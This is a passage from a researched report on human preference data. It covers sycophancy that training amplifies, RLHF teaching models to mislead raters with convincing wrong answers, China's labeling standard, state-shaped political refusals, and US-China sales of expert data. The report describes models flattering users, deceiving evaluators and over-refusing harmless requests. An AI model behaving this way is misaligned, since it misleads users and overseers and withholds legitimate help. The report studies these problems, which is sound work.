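| Chatbot Arena | users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, but not always. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the AI grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's raters favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2 points. Meta built Community Alignment, so the comparison favors its own dataset, but two other AI graders also found the smallest preference for agreeable answers in that dataset.

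Even a small lean in raters' choices can grow in training. Shapira and colleagues show that training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward. When two HH-RLHF answers differed in agreeableness, raters picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before training, and agreeing answers always score 0.35 higher. After training, it would agree 26% of the time at β = 1 and 51% at β = 4. With Community Alignment's smaller lean, the rate would rise only to 27% at β = 4.

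This example is too simple, since a good reward model also gives credit for being correct, but it shows why the choice of raters matters more as developers train harder. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behavior in every setup. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training.

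Raters aren't responsible for all sycophancy in language models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models straight out of pretraining already deferred to a wrong claim placed in the question, and deferred more when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects ("Are you sure?") mostly appeared after post-training. Versions trained on example answers but not yet on preference comparisons also did this more than their pretrained originals, so preference data can't be the only cause.

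Replacing human raters with AI feedback doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with rubrics that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

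### Wrong answers that convince

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs, although nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

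If raters used to accept 200 out of 500 wrong answers, a rise of 24 points means they now accept 320. Developers who use those judgments in the next round of training will reward the errors again. A majority vote among raters helps little because they all see the same persuasive argument.

The models in that experiment were small by 2026 standards, and a more capable model can presumably argue more convincingly for a wrong answer. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed that machine graders have a similar weakness.

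Extra labor could reduce this problem if it gave raters more time for each judgment. A center with spare workers could let a rater spend an hour checking a program that now gets five minutes, and could provide the search engines and other tools that made annotators more useful in the Skywork experiment. To do this, it would have to give up piece rates and volume targets. Even then, an hour may not be enough for someone who doesn't know the subject.

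### Whose preferences developers collect

Even careful and honest raters may have different preferences than the model's users. OpenAI, for example, chose InstructGPT's contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers.

The composition of a rater pool can decide which answers a reward model learns to favor. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another want a model to correct them bluntly. Raters will prefer the blunt answer in 75% of comparisons if the first group makes up 90% of the pool, but in only 42.5% if it makes up a quarter, and the reward model will then learn to favor the less blunt answer. Neither result depends on rater error, and collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same pool would only make the result more precise.

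*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, the largest attempt so far to collect preferences across countries. The dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the answers of 21 leading models did.

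Better sampling alone can't fix the problem behind that finding. If all the answers raters see express much the same values, raters who hold other values can't express them. The team therefore prompted models for deliberately different answers, and reward learning captured more of the variation.

How much the countries disagree depends on the question, and pooling their results can hide the disagreement. Community Alignment's annotators split almost evenly between more and less agreeable answers. This may be because they care little about agreeableness, or because annotators in one country prefer what those in another dislike. A reward model that gives each answer a single score would treat these two cases alike.

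### The Chinese labeling standard

The Chinese government has written detailed rules about what labelers may teach a model. The main document is the national standard GB/T 45674-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. *GB/T 45674-2025 English PDF* (2025), a listing by a seller of translations, classes it as a recommended standard, so compliance is formally voluntary. But many of its rules also appear in a companion standard for AI services, which authorities can use when companies register them. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the companion standard by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that competition may make the companion's stricter parts hard to enforce.

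The standard separates functional labeling, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety labeling, which is meant to make its answers safer. Each needs its own written rules. If checkers find an inaccurate functional label, someone has to redo it, but if they find illegal or harmful content, the organizer must discard the whole batch. At least one reviewer must approve every safety label, and the organizer must discard the batch if more than 5% fail.

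Labelers must take a training course and pass an exam before they start. The exam covers the law, the labeling rules, the tools, data security and how to recognize risks. Those who fail a later retest lose permission to work, at least temporarily. Organizers must divide the staff into labelers, reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors, and nobody may review a task they labeled. If labelers disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision.

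The political rules come from a list of 31 risks in the companion standard. Three are plainly political: inciting people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the country's image, and encouraging separatism or undermining social stability. Most of the others, such as pornography, discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate medical information, would be familiar to a Western developer. "False and harmful information" could be political or not, depending on who decides what is false.

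Neither example answers nor the preferred answer in a comparison may contain any of these risks. If a question raises one, the labeler has to write a reply that avoids the risk and gives "positive guidance". The published examples are harmless. In one, a user asks where to download pirated software, and the preferred answer declines and recommends legal alternatives. A labeler would treat a question about overthrowing the government the same way, and the reward model would learn to score the refusal higher.

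The final text differs a good deal from the April 2024 draft, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates:

| | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended share of safety labels | at least 30% of fine-tuning labels | at least 3% of all labels |
| Recommended minimum for each risk | none | 200 items |
| Labeling platform | preferably Chinese-made | must be secure; no preference on origin |
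| Labelers' exam | rules, tools, risks, data security | the same, plus laws and regulations |
| Several roles in one task | not allowed | only labeling and reviewing must be separate |
| Listed drafters | three organizations | dozens, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and police research bodies |

The reduction from 30% to 3% is the most important change. A dataset the size of DeepSeek's 800,000 fine-tuning examples would need 24,000 safety labels instead of 240,000. The companies that helped with the drafting may have pushed for this, since 30% would have been a heavy burden, but neither text includes a reason.

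Judging by the final numbers, political control also seems to require little labor. At five minutes each, 24,000 labels take 2,000 hours, or one person's working year. The minimum of 200 items for each of 31 risks comes to 6,200, of which only 600 would concern the three plainly political risks. Careful answers to political questions probably take longer than five minutes, and developers may make many more labels than the standard recommends. But a government could control a model's answers about politics with a few labelers, rather than 140,000, if it writes the rules they follow.

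The standard also lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, as a main concern. A shared national supply of labels could spread corrupted data to many developers at once.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

The companion standard requires Chinese developers to have two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not. The second bank has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so developers can't comply by having their models refuse every sensitive question. The model needs acceptable answers to these questions, and somebody has to decide which answers are acceptable.

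Chinese models' refusals seem to depend on whether a request concerns China and whether it could help people organize. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. One experiment kept a political request the same and changed only the setting, from China to a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, a difference that general caution can't easily explain.

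A second experiment varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people act together, and whether it supported or opposed the government. The potential for collective action affected refusals more than the political side did. Chinese models more often refused requests to mobilize people, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed posts that could bring people together but left a lot of harsh criticism online.

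However, the models were less selective than the censors. They also refused some criticism that could not have helped anyone organize, although they could distinguish it from criticism that could. This may be because a company risks punishment for an answer that goes too far but loses little by refusing a harmless question. The bank of questions that a model must answer discourages such refusals, but 500 questions can't cover much.

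These experiments don show that labelers caused the refusals, which could also come from the pretraining text, a company's own caution or a filter outside the model. But the difference between settings appeared in open-weight models, which suggests that at least some of the restriction is in the weights and remains when people download the model. Simple comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pan and Xu in which Chinese models refused sensitive political questions more often, but in their own tests the overall gap depended on which models they included.

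This also happens outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates when users asked about political figures in Russian. The other models didn't clearly refuse more often in their home languages. Some of the refusals in the study may not have been censorship, because models sometimes declined by saying they didn't know the person.

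### A representative sample or a single rulebook

A state could be better than most vendors at finding out what its population wants from AI. Vendors recruit from people who sign up, while a government can draw a sample that includes villagers, the elderly and people who have never used a chatbot. Sampling a thousand people in each of mainland China's 31 provincial regions would measure each region's answer to a yes-or-no question to within about 3 percentage points. If each person spent an hour on comparisons at the pay of an experienced labeler in Qingjian, wages would total around $120,000. Finding and visiting the people would cost much more, but India's publicly funded IndicVoices project managed to record more than 16,000 speakers in 22 languages.

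Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative pools of raters as one way to reduce sycophancy. Community Alignment's results fit that advice, but its annotators also had different instructions from the annotators of the other two datasets, so the results may not be due to who was in the pool.

Unlike respondents to a representative survey, workers at China's existing labeling centers are a poor sample of the country, since many centers hired young mothers in a few counties or students who needed an internship. The official counts don't show whose preferences the data contains.

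A rulebook can also cancel the benefit of a representative sample. If 31,000 people from every region have to prefer the same answer to a political question, the data records the opinion of whoever wrote the rule. A developer can't recover the labelers' own views, because nobody recorded them. The Chinese standard gives labelers more freedom on other matters, such as how blunt or formal a model should be. It defines preference labeling as scoring or ranking answers according to the labeler's preference. So if China ever funds representative sampling, it seems most likely to collect broad preferences on everyday questions and impose one set of answers on politics.

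American companies also impose rules without a public vote. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors, and Anthropic wrote the principles for its AI judge. But a dissatisfied user can switch to a company with different rules, while a national standard gives every domestic developer the same ones. An error or political bias in that standard will then appear in all their models, and comparing those models with each other won't reveal it.

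Democratic governments would face some of the same temptation. A ministry that pays for preference data will have opinions about which answer to a question on taxes or immigration is better, and it writes the raters' instructions. It could reduce the danger by publishing the instructions and the individual judgments, with enough information about the raters for outsiders to see where groups of raters disagree. Companies usually keep this material secret, but a government that isn't racing to build its own model has less reason to.

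## Cross-border sales of human data and proposals to restrict them

Developers can buy human data from other countries even when their own government organizes labelers and writes the rules those labelers follow. Chinese developers buy some of their data from the American vendors that supply OpenAI and Anthropic. These purchases can improve Chinese models without any work by Chinese labelers, and some Americans want to stop them.

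### What Forbes and ChinaTalk reported

The best-known investigation, published by Anna Tong of Forbes on August 5, 2026, put the six largest Chinese developers' spending with American data vendors at about $500 million a year. Roko's Basilisk's newsletter *The $500M Side Door*, which retells the Forbes article, describes vendors' sales teams going to a machine learning conference in Seoul and meeting Chinese developers who had lists of data they wanted to buy. Tencent's list included training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

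ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, then named nine vendors on November 11 in connection with work for Chinese developers. The strength of its evidence and the type of work varied, and EconoTimes cautions that the list doesn't show that all nine sold RL environments.

| Vendor | Reported link to Chinese developers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | about 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026; sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data ChinaTalk reviewed | declined to comment in August; confirmed Chinese clients by December |
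| AfterQuery | at least $50 million in recurring revenue | does not disclose customers |
| Surge AI | its chief executive traveled to China to meet developers | does not disclose customers |
| Turing | one of four vendors reported to have done business with Chinese developers | no reply to the New York Post |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | named by ChinaTalk | – |

Mercor's confirmation came during a public quarrel. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's Russian account of a later Forbes story, reports that the founders of Scale AI and Micro1 criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive replied that these clients bring in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Micro1 competes with Mercor, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing it. Scale's criticism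 is consistent with its own decision to walk away from a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds.

### The $500 million estimate

The $500 million figure is third-hand. Executives at Tencent and ByteDance estimated the size of the market, and two data-labeling entrepreneurs passed the estimate on to Forbes.

The amounts reported for individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million. Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so 2% of its second-quarter revenue was less than $12.3 million, or under $50 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives about $100 million. AfterQuery's figure is a minimum, but most of the other $400 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors. Surge took in $1.4 billion in 2025 and could have earned a large share of that $400 million, though no figure for its Chinese sales is public.

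A Chinese estimate is also lower, with 虎嗅网 putting China's core budget for high-end data at between just over 1 billion and 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). The two estimates may be compatible because Forbes counted all kinds of data labeling. But if the Chinese figure includes purchases from abroad, Chinese developers must be spending much less than $500 million on American expert data, and the gap between foreign and domestic orders is smaller than the Forbes figure suggests.

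Even $500 million would be small compared with American spending. Divided among six developers, it would come to about $83 million each, a twelfth of the roughly $1 billion a year that each leading American developer was spending on human data in 2025.

### Whether the purchases improved Chinese models

In January 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Surge was selling environments to Moonshot and Z.ai. In a passage quoted by Dagher, it added that access to them had "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is the analysts' inference, which they presented as a belief. Testing it would require Moonshot or Z.ai to train the same model with and without the purchased environments.

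In Surge's own research, training on the company's tasks improved GLM 4.6. This makes the claim more plausible, but it doesn't show that Z.ai bought any of Surge's tasks before releasing the model.

Mercor has published a similar result for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model. According to a guide Mercor released on September 1, the model trained on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, and its first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the market prices Barber and Denain report, the training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, very little for a company of Alibaba's size. The guide doesn't say that Alibaba bought them, and because the model's weights are public, Mercor could have run the experiment without Alibaba.

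### Why Chinese developers buy from Americans

ByteDance and Alibaba can already hire professionals in China for far less than Mercor pays, so a shortage of workers is a poor explanation for why they would buy human data from American vendors. Those vendors probably have more people who know how to turn a developer's request into good tasks and check the results.

The Chinese industry's problems support this explanation. 虎嗅网 describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labeled and the rest was padding. The buyer needed someone to choose the subcontractors and check more than the first 5% of the data, and more labelers wouldn't have helped.

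But Chinese developers may also buy ready-made data to save time. Forbes reported that it can reduce the time they spend testing ways to train a model. According to Roko's Basilisk, vendors work out their methods on custom projects for American developers, then make standard packages to sell to several buyers. A Chinese developer that buys a package benefits from months of trial and error that someone else paid for. It might buy one even if it had excellent data managers of its own.

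Some data may also be easier to get from Americans because of its subject. For example, a developer that wants its model to handle American tax returns needs people who know American tax law, and few of them live in China.

Knowing which products the developers buy would help to separate these explanations. Buying a finished dataset mainly saves time, while repeated custom orders suggest that the buyer can't find anyone at home to run the projects. The press reports describe both standard and adapted products but not how much money goes to each. The purchases are therefore only modest evidence that data management is scarcer than workers. The padded orders and the quality complaints that Lambert heard in Beijing are more direct evidence.

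### What American law covers

The main US restriction on selling data to China protects personal information. President Biden ordered it in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. By April 2025 the Justice Department had written the detailed rule, known as the Data Security Program. A data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company can face civil and criminal penalties.

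But most expert data isn't about a real person. Dagher points to section 202.249 of the rule, which excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", even when the data is a trade secret. Suppose a vendor pays a tax lawyer to invent a client, write a question about the client's taxes and add a rubric. The rule doesn't stop the vendor from selling the result to Alibaba. The rule might apply if the vendor sold the real tax files of 100,000 Americans. Vendors have other reasons to use invented clients in their tasks, as Mercor did for APEX-Agents, so the rule probably covers little of what they sell.

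Export controls may already apply to one of the reported buyers. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes. American companies generally need a license to send a listed company software that isn't publicly available, and an RL environment is largely software. If Surge sold environments to Z.ai, whether it needed a license would depend on what it delivered, how, and to which company. Dagher's statement that "virtually no laws" govern vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies may be slightly too strong, although most Chinese developers aren't on the Entity List.

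### Proposals in Washington

In the oldest and mildest proposal, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department's export control bureau monitor data labeling companies around the world. Hovde worried partly that foreign investment in American vendors could give competitors access to valuable data. Monitoring wouldn't stop any sales, but it could replace the third-hand $500 million figure with a reliable one, which Congress would need to judge the stronger proposals.

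Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, wants vendors to choose between selling to the US government and selling to Chinese companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that he objects to vendors that "package up our best human expertise" for such companies. Under his proposal, vendors could still sell to Chinese developers that aren't on the Pentagon's list.

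The effect would depend on which customer is worth more to each vendor. Mercor won a US government contract in July and gets only 1 or 2% of its revenue from China, so it might well choose the US government. Surge has had only small contracts with the Army and Air Force, according to Guancha's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). AfterQuery's $50 million from Chinese customers is more than twice what Scale got for a year of labeling for the Maven program. If most of that money comes from companies on the list, AfterQuery might give up government work and keep selling to China.

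Dagher's plan would leave vendors no such choice. The president would declare a national emergency over the supply of AI development services to China and other "countries of concern", and the Justice Department would extend the Data Security Program to cover these services. The new rule would list prohibited types of data, such as RL environments and expert-written reasoning, and ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers. For any other sale, the vendor would have to find out who owned the customer and what model the data would train. A vendor that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

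The plan is legally vulnerable because IEEPA exempts "informational materials" under the Berman Amendment, and a ban on selling information could also conflict with the First Amendment. Dagher would avoid both problems by restricting data sold as a service and designed to a customer's specifications, while leaving public datasets alone. This works for custom projects, but it's much less clear that it works for standard packages that vendors offer to anyone who can pay, which seem to be an important part of the Chinese trade.

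The House report of November 2026 endorses the concern but is less specific about a remedy. Its third finding is that "American firms are helping supply the data that trains PRC models", but none of the titles of its five groups of recommendations mentions data vendors. The closest are "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction" and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies". Buying a dataset from a willing vendor is not illicit extraction, so Congress would need a new rule to stop it. The committees' investigation focused on American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor), which are possible users of such models rather than sellers of human data.

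### Whether controls would work

Restrictions on these sales would be easier to enforce than those on many other products. Four American companies have most of the market, and there are only a handful of large Chinese buyers. A vendor can investigate six customers far more thoroughly than an AI company can investigate millions of chatbot users. Dagher adds that people who report IEEPA violations receive 10 to 30% of the penalties under existing law, and vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might report one. But many contractors may not know who the final customer is.

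Datasets are easier to smuggle than chips because they can be copied. A buyer in Singapore could send the same set of tasks to several Chinese developers in an afternoon. Dagher replies that chip smuggling is no reason to abandon chip controls, and that raising China's costs would still be an improvement.

That reply is stronger for human data than it first appears, because the data becomes outdated and the developer soon needs new tasks aimed at its model's latest weaknesses. Working with a vendor on these tasks through a front company is difficult without revealing a good deal about the model. Controls would therefore interfere more with custom work than with standard packages.

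Companies in other countries could take over some of the trade. Appen, an Australian vendor, already works for Chinese developers, according to Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. Sapien AI hires people around the world to collect and label data. Feng (2025) visited its new office in northeastern China, where about 60 employees were labeling maps of Chinese streets. Chinese companies also employ Kenyans directly. Most of this work is simpler than Mercor's, but a foreign vendor could hire experienced managers from American vendors. The United States would need its allies to adopt similar rules.

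Chinese developers could also make more use of open datasets, which Dagher's plan exempts, or train on American models' outputs, which AsiaOne reports they already do. They could buy from Chinese vendors too. A ban might give UniPat and its competitors the customers that the National Data Administration has been trying to create for the industry, along with the practice they need to improve. If the vendors' quality problems come mainly from inexperience, a ban could slow Chinese developers for a year or two but leave them with better suppliers.

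The loss to American vendors would vary. Resold datasets are said to be among their most profitable products, because the vendor has already paid for the work. If Mercor's gross margin on sales to Chinese customers were 80%, compared with 33% overall, and those sales made up 2% of its revenue, they would produce about 5% of its gross profit, which it could survive losing. AfterQuery's total revenue was running at an estimated $100 million a year in April, so it might lose close to half of its revenue.

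Sean Cai, a data consultant, told Forbes that restrictions would also hurt American open-source developers, since only the two or three richest companies could afford to build their own expert networks. That would be true if smaller developers depended on vendors that depended on Chinese sales. Mercor's figures suggest that the largest vendors don't depend on those sales, but AfterQuery's suggest that some smaller vendors might.

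A narrower ban, covering only data and environments for cybersecurity or biology, would be easier to defend. It would affect fewer sales, and the case for it wouldn't depend on how much American data helps Chinese models in general. ChinaTalk said such environments might have dangerous uses, but it did not establish that any reported sale covered these subjects. It also cautioned that coding tasks don't necessarily teach a model to attack computers. Tencent's request for cybersecurity data does show demand for it.

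### China's objections and its own plans

Guancha, a nationalist Chinese news site, accuses McCaul of hyping an AI race and forcing companies to take sides over a small amount of business. It describes the proposal as part of a wider effort to use national security as a pretext for extending restrictions from chips to data and talent. It also cites the official Chinese position that AI is not the exclusive property of major powers and shouldn't become a field of confrontation.

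If Chinese sales are only 1 or 2% of Mercor's revenue, it is hard to call them a large transfer of American expertise. But even a small purchase can matter to the buyer, as Mercor's experiment with 1,928 tasks suggests.

The appeal to openness is less convincing because China may restrict its own exports. Dagher writes that its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting the transfer of key training data abroad. A Financial Times article of July 21, listed by the Hoover Institution (2026), covers the broader talks on how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technologies and start-ups. Roko's Basilisk claims that Beijing has already decided to control expert data. Dagher describes only a consultation, however, and there is no sign that a rule had followed by early December.

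Such a rule would also conflict with other Chinese aims. The 2025 opinions on data labeling encourage companies to take work from abroad, which requires sending the results to foreign customers. The New York Times' *China Wants Its Data to Power the World’s A.I* (2026) reports that China wants its data to influence the world's chatbots. The government could try to restrict only some data, for example by exporting news archives while keeping difficult engineering problems at home. It would then have to decide which datasets to restrict, much as American officials would under Dagher's plan.

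### Action up to December 2026

None of the proposals to restrict sales of human data appears to have become law. The latest American measures instead concern chips and model outputs. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule as part of a wider clampdown on Chinese developers' access to both, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

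American AI companies may limit the trade before the government does. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using their models' outputs to train outside models. Vendors use leading models to write and check parts of their datasets, so the new terms could make some datasets harder to sell to Chinese developers. The big American developers could also refuse to buy from vendors that supply their Chinese competitors. Nearly all of Mercor's revenue comes from model developers, and only a percent or two from Chinese customers, so the company would have a much stronger reason to listen to the American developers than to McCaul.
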